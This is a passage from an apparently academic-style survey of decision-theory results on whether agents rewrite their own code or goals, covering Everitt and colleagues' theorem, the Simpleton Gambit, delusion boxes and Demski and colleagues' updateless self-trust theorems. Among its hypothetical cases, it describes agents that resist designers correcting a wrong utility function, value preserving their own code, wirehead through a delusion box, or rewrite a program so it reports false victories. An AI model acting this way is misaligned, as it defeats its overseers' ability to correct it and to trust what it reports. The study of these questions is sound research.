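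In another version of the model, the agent picks its next policy directly by giving its name, which could be a string of program code. Each action added to the model makes more policies possible, so policies always outnumber the actions that could select them, and some policies must go without names. The two versions lead to nearly the same results.

The theorem assumes that the agent can make any available change at any step. Everitt and colleagues say that this overestimates what real agents can do, and that their main result therefore also covers less capable agents. An agent that declines every change when all are available will also decline when only a few are.

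The theorem also assumes that the agent can combine any outward action with any utility function, including its present one. Gallow's Sia cannot do this, because pressing the left button always changes her goal. The agent in North America cannot do it either, because its only button destroys it and starts a different machine in China. The theorem therefore does not apply to either agent, even though nobody inspects or predicts them.

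### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of valuing an action. In the formulas below, Q is the action's value, E averages over the percepts that might follow, and V(π) is the value of the later steps if policy π chooses the actions. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less.

- Hedonistic: Q = E[u_{t+1} + γV(π)]
- Ignorant: Q = E[u_t + γV(π)]
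- Realistic: Q = E[u_t + γV(π_{t+1})]

A hedonistic agent scores each step by the utility function it will have just installed. Ignorant and realistic agents both use their present function, u_t, to score the whole future. An ignorant agent expects its present policy, π, to keep choosing its actions whatever it installs, while a realistic agent expects the new policy, π_{t+1}, to take over.

Suppose the factory agent can install a function that gives every outcome a utility of 1, the highest the model allows. Its successor would have no reason to prefer one action to another, so suppose it leaves the machine off. Let 100 paperclips a day count as a utility of 1, so the old program's average of 79 counts as 0.79, and let γ be 0.9. Counting from the first morning, the old program is worth 0.79 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 7.9.

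| Agent | Value of keeping the old function | Value of installing the constant function |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 7.9 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Realistic | 7.9 | 0 |

The paper's theorem about hedonistic agents states that installing the constant function is always optimal for them. This is because no step can score more than 1, so no future can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here, and the constant function guarantees that total. In the paper's example, a chess-playing agent discovers that it can reset its utility function to 1 by sending a command through its text interface. After sending the command, it no longer has a reason to play chess and only needs to make sure that nobody changes the function back.

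For ignorant agents, the theorem involves two policies that differ in a single self-modification. The agent expects the same percepts and the same later actions from both, so it values them equally. It may therefore damage its own circuits without expecting any loss.

The paper measures harm by the original utility function. Hedonistic and ignorant agents can both do arbitrarily badly by that measure while following policies that are optimal by their own standards. This supports the "only if" half of the paper's conclusion that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent foresees its effects and judges the future by its current utility function. However, it does so only for the kinds of agent the paper compares, and an ignorant agent might be lucky and never make a harmful change.

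### The proof for realistic agents

The "if" half is the main theorem. It concerns a realistic agent whose initial policy is optimal under its initial utility function. The agent may later adopt other policies, but whatever it observes, each action it takes is worth as much, under the initial utility function, as the action its initial policy would have chosen.

The proof begins by replacing any agent that rewrites itself with one that takes the same outward actions but never changes. If percepts depend only on outward actions, both agents can expect the same observations and utility. An agent can therefore do as well as possible by finding the best outward policy and always keeping it.

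This shows only that some optimal policy makes no changes. To cover all optimal policies, the proof goes forward one step at a time. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and now considers installing a policy that would do worse than the original after some percept. The new policy does no better than the original after any other percept, and the model gives every percept a nonzero probability, so the new policy is worse on average. An optimal agent will not install it, so its next action will also be optimal.

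The guarantee covers only situations that the agent reaches. A later policy may contain a disastrous instruction for a situation that following the policy prevents.

The designers may also dislike a harmless change. If they gave the agent the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If they made it try unfamiliar actions in order to learn, it may remove that habit because exploring lowers its expected utility. The theorem permits this because an agent with such a habit did not start with an optimal policy. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess agent rewriting the chessboard program to report victories, since that changes what the agent observes but not its utility function.

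### Where the proof needs modification independence

Everitt and colleagues assume that "the belief ρ and all utility functions" are modification-independent, meaning that their values don't depend on the self-modifying parts of past actions. The belief ρ gives the probability of each percept after each history. Each function must treat two histories the same if they have the same outward actions and percepts, even if the agent rewrote itself in only one of them. They consider this assumption reasonable if the agent's internals have "some integrity", so that percepts cannot depend on what the agent does to itself.

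The first stage of the proof requires the assumption to replace a self-modifying agent with an unchanging one that behaves the same way. Without the assumption, the two agents might behave alike but observe different things. The step-by-step stage requires it again when averaging over percepts, because it uses the same probabilities for the new policy as for the old one.

Omega's offer makes those probabilities differ. Suppose the paperclip agent takes no outward action and only chooses between keeping U and installing W, which would make its successor spend half its matter on staples. The agent's next percept is either a delivery of 900 units of matter or no delivery.

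| Utility function installed | Paperclips if the matter arrives | Paperclips if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1,000 | 100 |
| W | 500 | 50 |

Whichever percept the agent receives, it makes twice as many paperclips with U as with W. If the matter were equally likely to arrive whether the agent kept U or installed W, with probability q, keeping U would yield 1,000q + 100(1 − q) paperclips and installing W would yield half as many. The proof's conclusion that the agent keeps U would then be correct. But Omega delivers the matter only to an agent with W, so the agent would make 500 paperclips with W and 100 with U, and it changes its goal.

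The faulty step resembles the usual argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which is that doing so yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. In each case, one option is better in every column of the table, but this guarantees a higher expected value only if the choice doesn't change the probabilities of the columns.

People can easily leave out the assumption when they restate the theorem. Everitt and colleagues include it in the theorem, but not in the abstract or the three main claims in their conclusion. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a commentary on work by the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, gives the informal argument with much the same two conditions. According to this argument, an entity will never take an action if it cares only about maximizing its utility function and can predict that the action would alter that function. The paperclip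 agent meets both conditions but still takes Omega's offer.

### What else does the assumption exclude?

Modification independence restricts the agent's beliefs, which may not match the world. If Omega exists but the agent has never heard of it, the theorem applies and the agent keeps U. If the agent wrongly believes that Omega is offering 900 units, the theorem does not apply, and the agent may change its goal and get nothing in return.

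A designer could try to make the theorem true of an agent by giving it beliefs that always ignore self-modifications. Such an agent would turn down Omega's offer, but only because its predictions take no account of which utility function it installs. Even if it installed W and received the matter a hundred times, it would never learn that one led to the other. Each refusal would leave it with 400 fewer paperclips, which is a loss by its own standard.

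The assumption is also stronger than a fairness assumption, which lets the environment respond to an agent's policy. The threatener described earlier predicts perfectly and leaves alone any agent that would refuse to pay. The paperclip agent can install a policy of paying or refusing without changing its outward action, but its next percept is a threat only if it installs the paying policy. The percept therefore depends on the self-modification, even though the threatener cares only about behaviour. A realistic agent that would otherwise pay gains 30 paperclips by rewriting itself, so the theorem has to exclude this case. For the same reason, it excludes the bargaining agents that Miller and colleagues describe.

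Whether Newcomb's problem satisfies the assumption depends on how one interprets the model's probability for each percept given the agent's outward action, and CDT and EDT interpret it differently. Under EDT's interpretation, the opaque box is 99% likely to be full if the agent takes only that box. Knowing the agent's code adds nothing once one knows which boxes it takes, so the assumption can hold, and a realistic agent takes one box without having to modify itself. Under CDT's interpretation, the agent's choice of boxes doesn't affect what the opaque box contains, but the code it installs before the scan does. The percept then depends on a self-modification, which violates the assumption.

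The theorem also excludes some cases that involve no other agents. If faster code led to more paperclips, the number of paperclips the agent observed would depend on its self-modification. The assumption means that the agent expects no such benefit, so it is indifferent to the kind of speed-up that Everitt and colleagues wanted to allow. The requirement that utility functions ignore self-modifications also rules out an agent that cares directly about its own goals.

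### The Simpleton Gambit

In 2011, five years before the theorem, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring described an environment that violates this assumption. Their paper *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* studies environments that can read the agents' code but not change it. In the paper's central thought experiment, the Simpleton Gambit, the environment offers an agent an extremely high reward for turning itself into a simpleton, a program that takes the same default action forever. As LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* explains, the reward is larger than any the agent could otherwise get, so an agent that maximizes utility accepts.

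Suppose an agent normally receives a reward of 0.79 at each step, and the environment offers it a reward of 1 at every step once it is a simpleton. With γ = 0.9, refusing is worth 7.9 and accepting is worth 10. The agent foresees that it will never make another decision and judges the future by its present utility function, so it is realistic in Everitt and colleagues' sense. It still destroys its own ability to pursue its goal, because it will receive more reward as a simpleton than it could obtain by continuing to act for itself.

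Accepting is dangerous if the offer may be false, since a simpleton cannot correct the mistake. If the agent would receive nothing after accepting a false offer, it should accept only if it gives the offer a probability above 0.79 of being genuine. The paperclip agent could accept Omega's offer at odds of only one in nine because its successor, unlike a simpleton, would go on making some paperclips even if Omega cheated.

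Orseau and Ring considered agents with different goals. Their reinforcement-learning agent maximizes a reward signal from the environment. A goal-seeking agent tries to bring about one particular event as early as possible. A prediction-seeking agent tries to predict its observations correctly, while a knowledge-seeking agent seeks observations that rule out as many theories about its environment as possible. They also described a survival agent, whose only goal is to keep its original code.

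| Agent | Becomes a simpleton for a large enough payment? | Uses the delusion box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Yes | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Yes | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | Unclear | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | Yes | No, at least not constantly |
| Survival | No | Probably not |

The last column comes from a companion paper by Ring and Orseau, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, in which each agent has a device for replacing its own observations. The reinforcement-learning agent sets the device to show the maximum reward, and the prediction-seeking agent sets it to produce a sequence that is easy to predict. The knowledge-seeking agent has little use for the device, because made-up observations teach it nothing about the world. But the Simpleton Gambit can tempt it, since the environment can offer it real information in return.

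The prediction-seeking agent is hard to bribe for a different reason. If it learns well, it makes only a limited number of wrong predictions before it understands its environment and predicts almost everything correctly. The environment then has little left to offer it. An environment also has little to offer a reinforcement-learning agent that already uses a delusion box to give itself the maximum reward at every step. Such an agent could not gain from the gambit, but it could still lose by being switched off or altered. Ring and Orseau argue that in suitable conditions it behaves exactly like a survival agent.

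A survival agent refuses the gambit by definition, because it values nothing more than its present code. A theorem that it never chooses to change its code would need no assumption about bribes. But others can still control what it does. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that can write to the agent's code. Whenever the agent takes a certain action, the environment deletes the agent's program for one step and then restores it. Once the agent thinks such an environment is likely enough, it never takes that action again, so it would not find out if the environment stopped punishing the action.

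### Hibbard's tie-breaking rule

Hibbard's earlier result that an agent will not modify itself needs a similar assumption. Everitt and colleagues treat the way his agents value actions as equivalent to the way their realistic agents do, and his model also includes actions that change the agent's later policy. His tie-breaking rule does not stop the agent from accepting Omega's offer, because the rule permits any change that brings a strict gain, and the offer would bring 400 extra paperclips. His proposition can therefore be true only if the agent expects no one to reward it for adopting a new policy.

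The same applies if somebody merely predicts the agent. An agent that deters a threatener by installing a policy of refusal gains 30 paperclips. Hibbard's proof also differs from Everitt and colleagues' in assuming that an optimal policy exists, while theirs proves it. This makes their theorem more complete, but it doesn't protect either result against predictors or inspectors.

### Is it irrational to abandon a goal?

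Even without a predictor, the theorem leaves open whether a rational agent has to value the future as a realistic agent does. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan and colleagues, argues that giving up a goal need not be irrational. The argument relies on a distinction between means-rationality, which is taking suitable steps towards one's goals, and ends-rationality, which is choosing one's goals for good reasons. People who expect advanced AI systems to protect their goals usually appeal only to means-rationality, because they want the claim to hold whatever goals a system has.

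In one of the paper's examples, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever somebody offers it to her. On Monday night she abandons this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a friend's cake. Her refusal doesn't go against any goal she has on Tuesday, and nobody offered her cake on Monday, when she still had the goal.

The critic who called Marian irrational for not pressing her button would say that Ronya is also irrational to give up her goal. Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to deprive oneself of the means to a present goal. If Ronya locked herself in a room on Monday and still wanted the cake on Tuesday, she would have defeated her own purpose. But they make an exception for giving up the goal itself, because by the time she fails to achieve it, she is no longer trying to.

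The critic replied that a choice can be irrational before it leads to any failure, and this reply seems stronger than the exception. Means-rationality concerns how one chooses, and a person who sells their only ladder today, knowing they need it for tomorrow's work, has already chosen badly. Defending the exception requires a reason to treat a goal differently from a ladder. The reason offered is that only failures at goals one still has count, which is the point in dispute.

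Suppose that on Monday Ronya wants to minimize the number of times she is offered cake and doesn't eat it. If she abandons this goal, she will refuse cake on Tuesday. A realistic agent judges both days by Monday's goal, so it counts that refusal as a failure and keeps the goal. If a refusal counts only while she has the goal, keeping it and abandoning it both lead to no failures, and she may do either. Now suppose that if she keeps the goal, there is a one-in-ten chance that she can't reach the cake in time. Keeping the goal then leads to 0.1 expected failures, while abandoning it still leads to none. An agent that counted failures this way would have a reason to give up every goal it might not achieve.

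Some readers therefore took the argument to be about Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agents, which install whatever goal is easiest to satisfy. Southan denied this in an online discussion of the paper, claiming only that abandoning a goal is permissible, not that an agent benefits from it or is likely to do it. Southan also agreed that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. This narrower position is easier to defend, but it has less bearing on the theorem, which describes how agents with a certain value function act and does not depend on calling other agents irrational.

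Other critics suggested that the argument applies only to very short-sighted agents. If an agent looks one step ahead and has two actions that each produce ten paperclips, one of which also makes it want cakes instead, it sees a tie and may choose either. If it looks two steps ahead, it usually sees that the change would lead to fewer paperclips, and keeps its goal. Southan replied that the argument does not depend on short-sightedness, since Ronya knows what she will do on Tuesday. They disagree about whether having a goal includes caring if it is fulfilled after one no longer has it.

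*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) raises a separate problem about self-preservation. Surviving may help an agent achieve one of its goals without helping it achieve its goals as a whole, so the usefulness of survival for one goal does not show that the agent will try to survive. The same could be said of preserving a single goal. An agent that wants both paperclips and staples might give up wanting paperclips if that got it enough staples. Everitt and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem because its utility function covers everything the agent wants, including how it trades off paperclips against staples.

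Modification independence holds in Ronya's case because nobody rewards her for abandoning her goal, but it doesn't stop her from abandoning it. The theorem excludes her by assuming that the agent scores Tuesday by the utility function it has on Monday. A designer who wants to rely on the theorem therefore needs evidence that the agent values its future this way and that it expects no one to reward it for changing its goal.

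## How does a fairness assumption let updateless agents trust themselves?

Everitt and colleagues' theorem excludes a threatener that predicts how an agent will respond, even though such a threatener cares only about the agent's behaviour. This exclusion seems unnecessary for an agent that follows UDT. The agent already does what it would have wanted to commit to, so it should gain nothing by rewriting itself to refuse the threat. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues prove three theorems to this effect, all of which allow predictors as long as the agent's results depend only on its policy.

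For years after Wei Dai introduced UDT, nobody published a theorem of this kind. The forum post *In Defense of Open Minded UDT* pointed out that this left open whether UDT was reflectively consistent.

Demski and colleagues divide an agent into moments, with one decision at each. The agent at one moment trusts its later self if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that later self. The definition also covers trust between two different agents, such as when a person could alter an AI system but chooses not to. The theorems concern a single agent and its later choices.

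### A self-modifying action and its twin

In the paper's model, a policy assigns one action to each observation, and an observation includes the agent's memories. A self-modifying action replaces the agent's response to one or more observations, whatever the policy assigned before. Each self-modifying action has a twin that looks identical from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. For the robot with the soldering iron, the twin is pretending to solder.

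Suppose the paperclip agent can make only two observations. In the evening it sees a soldering iron and can wait, solder or pretend to solder. Soldering rewires it to refuse any threat. In the morning it may see a threat, and can then pay or refuse. It doesn't remember the evening.

We find the effective policy by replacing each self-modifying action with its twin and changing the rest of the policy to include the response that the self-modifying action would have forced. We repeat this until no self-modifying actions are left.

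| Policy (evening; response to a threat) | Effective policy |
|---|---|
| Wait; pay | Wait; pay |
| Wait; refuse | Wait; refuse |
| Pretend; pay | Pretend; pay |
| Pretend; refuse | Pretend; refuse |
| Solder; pay | Pretend; refuse |
| Solder; refuse | Pretend; refuse |

An agent with the policy "solder; pay" never pays, because soldering overwrites the instruction to pay by the morning. To an observer, it behaves just like an agent that pretends to solder and then chooses to refuse.

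The model assumes that this procedure always ends and always gives the same answer. It therefore excludes self-modifications that trigger one another forever, and pairs of modifications that force different responses depending on which comes first. It also assumes that every modification is certain to work.

The requirement that each modification have a twin also excludes Gallow's Sia and the agent in North America, because neither can press its button without changing. Everitt and colleagues' theorem excludes them too.

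### The theorem for UDT 1.1

Dai's original version, now called UDT 1.0, chooses each action separately. In 2010 he proposed UDT 1.1, which chooses a complete policy in one step. It picks the policy π that maximizes E[U | π], the utility the agent expects from following π given its beliefs before making any observation (its prior).

In Vladimir Nesov's "counterfactual mugging", Omega flips a coin and asks for $10 on heads. UDT 1.1 has already adopted the policy of paying, so it gains nothing from a device that would force it to pay.

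To turn this into a theorem, Demski and colleagues assume Policy Fairness. If two policies M and N have the same effective policy, then

E[U | M] = E[U | N].

The environment may punish agents for walking east, since they can walk another way, but not for running on one kind of processor instead of another, since the processor doesn't affect the policy.

Theorem 1 states that under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy. The proof is short:

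1. Let M be any policy that includes a self-modification, and let N be its effective policy. By construction, N includes no self-modifications.
2. Since N has no self-modifications to remove, the effective policy of N is N itself. M and N therefore have the same effective policy.
3. By Policy Fairness, E[U | M] = E[U | N].
4. So M cannot score higher than every policy without self-modifications, because N is one of them and scores just as high.

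In the example, the threatener does not threaten any agent that it predicts would refuse. The policies "solder; pay", "pretend; refuse" and "wait; refuse" are therefore each worth 100 paperclips, while the policies under which the agent would really pay are worth 70. Soldering ties for the highest value, so the agent may still solder, but it doesn't need to.

Policy Fairness is an explicit version of the assumption hidden in the stability proof. That proof also took for granted that a successor would follow the best policy, which a CDT agent fails to do in Newcomb's problem. UDT 1.1 avoids this difficulty because it chooses the whole policy and then follows it.

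### Four cases

To test a problem against Policy Fairness, compare an agent that rewires itself with one that behaves identically without rewiring.

| Case | Agent that rewires itself | Agent that behaves the same without rewiring | Does Policy Fairness hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that is right 99% of the time | $990,000 | $990,000 | Yes |
| Threatener that predicts before acting | 100 paperclips | 100 paperclips | Yes |
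| Omega's 900 units for an agent that wants W | 500 paperclips | 50 paperclips | No |
| Omega destroys ten paperclips if the agent rewires itself | 90 paperclips | 100 paperclips | No |

Unlike a CDT agent, a UDT 1.1 agent does not need to consider when the predictor scanned it in Newcomb's problem. Its expectations are conditional on its whole policy, and a good predictor will have foreseen that policy no matter when it made the prediction, so the agent takes one box.

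Omega's offer fails the test because Omega reads the agent's code and delivers nothing to an agent that still wants only paperclips, even if that agent divides its matter evenly. In other words, installing W has no twin, because anyone who reads the code can tell a pretence from the real change. If Omega instead rewarded any agent that it predicted would use half its matter for staples, the agent could keep its goal, adopt that policy and make the same 500 paperclips.

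The penalty for rewiring also violates Policy Fairness, but the conclusion still holds because the penalty gives the agent another reason not to rewire itself. The proof requires only that a self-modifying policy score no higher than its effective policy. The opposite penalty would break the conclusion. If Omega destroys ten paperclips belonging to any agent that does *not* rewire itself, soldering is worth 100 and pretending is worth 90, so the agent solders.

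A theorem about UDT agents can thus allow Newcomb's problem and the threatener, both of which a theorem about CDT agents must exclude if the agent can rewire itself before the prediction. Both kinds of agent would accept Omega's 900 units, so both theorems need some restriction on inspectors.

Like modification independence, Policy Fairness concerns what the agent expects, which may differ from what will happen. Demski's *Coherent Care* (2026) instead makes fairness part of its definition of a decision problem, which is a function that takes the agent's decision procedure and returns an outcome and a utility. The function can run the procedure on any number of situations, including imaginary ones, but it cannot read the source code. Omega's offer does not fit this definition, but Newcomb's problem does, because the function can run the procedure once to fill the opaque box and again for the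 actual choice.

The essay also requires a problem to be calibrated, meaning roughly that an agent's beliefs match what happens when it faces the problem. In the standard Smoking Lesion problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. CDT recommends smoking, so if everyone knowingly followed CDT, everyone would smoke, and smoking could not be a sign of the lesion. A CDT agent therefore cannot consistently believe that smoking is a sign of the lesion in agents like itself. Demski thinks it is unfair to judge a decision procedure by how it performs when it starts from false beliefs.

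### Does the agent keep its utility function?

Theorem 1 has little direct bearing on changes to an agent's goals. The model uses one utility function, U, throughout, and treats a self-modification as only a list of new responses. Installing a staple-counting function therefore matters in the model only through the choices it would lead the agent to make. If Policy Fairness holds, the agent gains nothing by installing that function, because the agent could make the same choices while still wanting paperclips.

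A replacement function that led to the same choices as U would tie with U, and the agent might install it. This matters little as long as the model includes every observation the agent could make. But if the designers left some situations out of the model, two functions could agree in all the listed situations and differ in the others, as the two versions of W did when Omega made a second offer.

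The model also cannot represent a modification whose effect depends on the policy it replaces, such as "from now on, do the opposite of what you would have done". Demski and colleagues say a more realistic treatment would start from changes to the agent's source code and work out which responses they affect.

### Trusting a choice that one cannot predict

Theorem 1 allows predictors, but the paper describes it as unsatisfying. UDT 1.1 settles every response in a single calculation, so no earlier choice has to trust a later one. A real agent also couldn't choose this way, because it would have too many policies to compare. Ten possible observations with ten available actions each give ten billion policies.

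The objection rests on the Vingean Principle, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff formulated in 2013 and named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Under this principle, a theorem about trust must allow for an earlier agent that cannot predict what the later one will do and has to rely on more general knowledge of how it chooses. For example, chess players can trust themselves to find a good move tomorrow without knowing which move it will be.

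Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* applies the same standard to reflective oracles, imaginary devices that let an agent look ahead to the output of any computation, including its own. They make it possible to describe an agent that reasons about itself with probabilities. But trusting an agent is easy when everything it will do can be foreseen, so results that depend on these oracles do not explain trust between realistic agents.

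UDT 1.0 comes closer to what the principle requires, because it chooses each action while uncertain about the others. But this uncertainty can mislead it, as Dai noticed when he proposed UDT 1.1. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a game. Somebody asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks again. The agent receives $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise.

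Suppose in each round the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that it presses green in the other round, whatever it does in this one. Pressing green is then worth 0.2 × 10 = $2 and pressing red is worth 0.8 × 5 = $4. UDT 1.0 therefore presses red both times and receives $5, although pressing green both times would have given it $10. It makes this mistake whenever it puts the chance of green in the other round below one in three. UDT 1.1 compares whole policies, so it presses green both times.

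If the agent could press green in the first round and also rewire itself to press green in the second, it would expect $10, so it would strictly prefer to rewire itself. Nobody has predicted or inspected it, and Policy Fairness holds, because the money depends only on which buttons it presses. A theorem about UDT 1.0 must also rule out this kind of failure.

Theorem 2 establishes self-trust for updateless agents by adding an assumption called Policy Coordination. If a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then each of its actions, judged on its own, must score at least as high as the action the agent actually takes at the same observation. The button game violates this assumption because always pressing green is worth $5 more than always pressing red, but in each round judged on its own, green scores $2 and red scores $4.

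The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at some observation UDT 1.0 strictly prefers soldering to every action that does not modify it, so its actual policy includes soldering. Policy Fairness implies that its effective policy is worth exactly as much as its actual policy. Policy Coordination then implies that the effective policy's action at that observation, pretending to solder, scores at least as high as soldering, which contradicts the supposition.

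Demski and colleagues are not much happier with this theorem. They call Policy Coordination "bold and unjustifiable" because it comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good. It does not explain how the agent could reach that belief by thinking about how it decides.

### The assumptions behind Theorem 3

The last theorem in the main text has the agent reason about its own decision procedure. It considers a choice now, which might be a self-modification, and a later choice that the modification would affect. It makes five assumptions:

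- **Limited Self-Modification:** each self-modification changes exactly one response, which is not the response the agent is now making, and it cannot force a further self-modification.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness:** soldering has the same expected utility as pretending to solder, given that the agent would make the forced response anyway.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax:** if the agent knows only that its later action will be the one belonging to the best combination of the two choices, it expects at least as much utility as that combination is worth.
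- **Action Coordination:** the agent is certain that the later action with the highest score on its own is also the one that belongs to the best combination.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure:** the agent is certain that it chooses by UDT 1.0, though it need not know which actions this will lead to.

Fine-Grained Fairness gives the same results as Policy Fairness in the four cases above. When the threatener predicts first, soldering is worth 100 paperclips, and so is pretending to solder if the agent would refuse. With Omega's offer, installing W is worth 500 paperclips, and pretending to install it is worth 50, even if the agent would divide its matter evenly.

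The proof goes from the value of soldering to the value of the best action that leaves the agent unchanged. In this table, "best action now" always means the best action that leaves the agent unchanged.

| Expected utility of | Compared with the row above | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Soldering now | | |
| Pretending now, given that the later action is the forced one | Equal | Fine-Grained Fairness |
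| The best combination of an action now and a later action | At least as high | No combination beats the best one |
| The best action now, given that the later action is "whichever belongs to the best combination" | At least as high | Faith in Joint Argmax |
| The best action now, given that the later action is "whichever scores highest on its own" | Equal | Action Coordination |
| The best action now | Equal | Knowledge of Decision Procedure |

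The final row is at least as high as the first, so the agent does not strictly prefer to solder. In the last three rows, the agent knows its later action only by description and never has to work out what that action will be, which is why the paper describes the result as satisfying the Vingean Principle.

Action Coordination still excludes some versions of the button game, but it holds when the agent gives its other press more than a one-in-three chance of being green. Green then scores highest on its own and is also part of the best combination. An alternative proof in the paper's appendix uses a stronger assumption, that learning one choice never changes what the other should be. The button game violates this assumption whatever the probability, because an agent that learned it had pressed red in one round should also press red in the other. The authors prefer the proof in the main text.

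### How strong is Faith in Joint Argmax?

Demski and colleagues compare this assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The agent must value its action as highly as if it had foreseen it, even though it doesn't have to foresee it. They say this almost violates the Vingean Principle.

Suppose the best combination of the factory agent's choices tonight and tomorrow is worth 79 paperclips. The agent knows that tomorrow it will choose whatever it calculates to be best, but it thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the result will be worth only 49. It then expects 0.9 × 79 + 0.1 × 49 = 76 paperclips from leaving the choice until tomorrow. If it could wire in the right action tonight, it would expect 79, so it would rather rewire itself. The theorem therefore fails for an agent with this modest self-doubt, even though its surroundings are fair.

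The paper presents all its results as mathematical sketches, and the draft is rough in places. The proof of Theorem 3, for instance, cites two of the assumptions under names that differ from those in their definitions. The paper also calls its restrictions on self-modification "obviously severe". An agent that installed a new utility function would usually change many responses at once, and Limited Self-Modification excludes that. According to the paper, future work should be able to relax this restriction considerably, but not entirely. An agent that changes itself permanently will never have seen all the consequences, so it cannot learn from experience whether such a change was good.

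The theorem also needs an agent that can form expectations about its own expectations. Paul Christiano and colleagues have shown how to do this without contradiction, but no real computer could run their system.

Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust*, treats every action as having some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, rather than sharply separating self-modifying actions from all others (Demski, *Understanding Trust: Project Update*, 2026). This covers cases like the Mars rover that runs into a rock, which a list of deliberate self-modifications would leave out. In writing notes from 2025, Demski credits the mathematician Scott Garrabrant with the idea of improving the theorems by letting instances of a UDT agent communicate.

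### Where does the prior come from?

UDT judges every policy by the agent's prior, so the prior matters more than in CDT or EDT, which need only the agent's beliefs at the time it chooses. *Coherent Care* considers this a real drawback of UDT. For any calibrated problem, some prior leads UDT to the best policy, but the problem does not supply that prior, and no single procedure is best for all such problems.

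An agent with limited computing time is worse off, because its earliest beliefs about the results of its own calculations can be almost anything. If it followed the commitments it would have made at that stage, it might be acting on nonsense. Demski and colleagues want it to act on what it has worked out since, unless it has a good reason not to.

They illustrate this with a version of counterfactual mugging. Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every degree of bias equally likely, and the agent sees some practice flips before the one that counts. Suppose that if the final flip lands tails, Omega asks what the agent would have done on heads after seeing the same practice flips. The agent should then learn from the practice flips. Paying is worth it only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. After eight heads in eight practice flips, the chance is 9/10 and a UDT 1.1 agent pays. After ten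 heads in ten, it is 11/12 and the agent refuses.

Now suppose Omega instead pays out with probability equal to the agent's chance of paying, averaged over all the practice flips it might have seen. Paying after ten heads now raises the agent's chance of getting $100 whenever the final flip lands tails, whatever the practice flips showed. So the agent pays no matter which practice flips it sees. UDT 1.1 takes evidence into account exactly when Omega does so in reasoning about the agent.

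Demski and colleagues hope to get the same behaviour for conclusions an agent reaches by thinking. They start from logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power can assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time. So far they have only conjectured which further conditions would produce a theorem.

### An attempt to do without perfect foresight

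*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* (2026) tries to weaken the assumption by letting the agent learn. The paper is unsigned, but it appears on the personal website of Ed, a PhD student in mathematics. Ed is probably Eduard Kapelko, who published *Cyclic Ablation* (2025), because the site also lists a paper on "cyclic ablation".

The paper first repeats the proof of Theorem 3 with an allowance for error. If the agent may undervalue its later choice by up to ε, it prefers a self-modification by at most ε. This part is sound, because the other steps do not increase the error. The factory agent undervalues tomorrow's choice by 3 paperclips, so it would give up at most 3 paperclips to rewire itself.

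The paper next argues that if an agent faces the same kind of choice over and over, its average error tends to zero. However, several of the main theorems assume that the truly best action is not a self-modification, which is nearly the conclusion they are meant to support. They add only that the agent's estimates will come to reflect this on average.

A later theorem avoids that assumption. It applies to an agent that commits to trying every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, but more and more rarely, in a problem where each combination's average payoff stays the same. The agent eventually learns which combination is best, and its average preference for self-modification tends to zero. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that faces its choice only once.

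Even for a repeated choice, an average is a weak guarantee. Suppose an agent values rewiring itself 30 paperclips more than staying as it is in rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on, and has no preference for rewiring in any other round. After a million rounds it has had this preference seven times, so the average preference is about 0.0002 paperclips per round. But if the agent cannot undo the change, acting on the preference in any one of those seven rounds would rewire it permanently.

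All these theorems still assume Limited Self-Modification and Fine-Grained Fairness. Fairness also lets the agent learn what rewiring is worth without rewiring itself. The agent can pretend to rewire, make the response that rewiring would have forced, and see what happens. The proof assumes that the agent will apply what it learns this way to real rewiring, which it never tries. If Omega pays only agents that have really changed, the agent will never discover the offer by pretending.

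## Which other proofs build the condition into their setup?

Everitt and colleagues state modification independence as an assumption of their theorem, and Demski and colleagues do the same with Policy Fairness. Other proofs include the restriction in their description of the situations they cover, where a reader can easily miss it, and in one proof it is only five words in brackets. Proofs about agents that act only on what they can prove need a much weaker restriction, but their results are also weaker.

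### A leader chooses a successor

The usual arguments for maximizing expected utility start from an agent's preferences. If someone would pay to swap an apple for bread, then swap the bread for chocolate and the chocolate for the apple, a trader can take their money and leave them with the apple they started with. The online post *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* objects that an agent may not mind losing money, and may not have preferences at all. It starts instead from the idea that agents, given the choice, keep behaving as they do.

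In the post, a lottery is a set of outcomes with their probabilities. A scenario offers an agent an ordered list of actions, each of which leads to a lottery. The agent is a consequentialist if its choice depends only on this list. This requirement is so weak that an agent meets it even if it always picks the first action, or always picks the action whose expected value is closest to 12.

The post then imagines the leader of an organisation, who is about to retire:

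1. The leader picks a successor.
2. Chance selects a scenario, with probabilities that do not depend on which successor the leader picked.
3. The successor picks an action, and its lottery determines the outcome.

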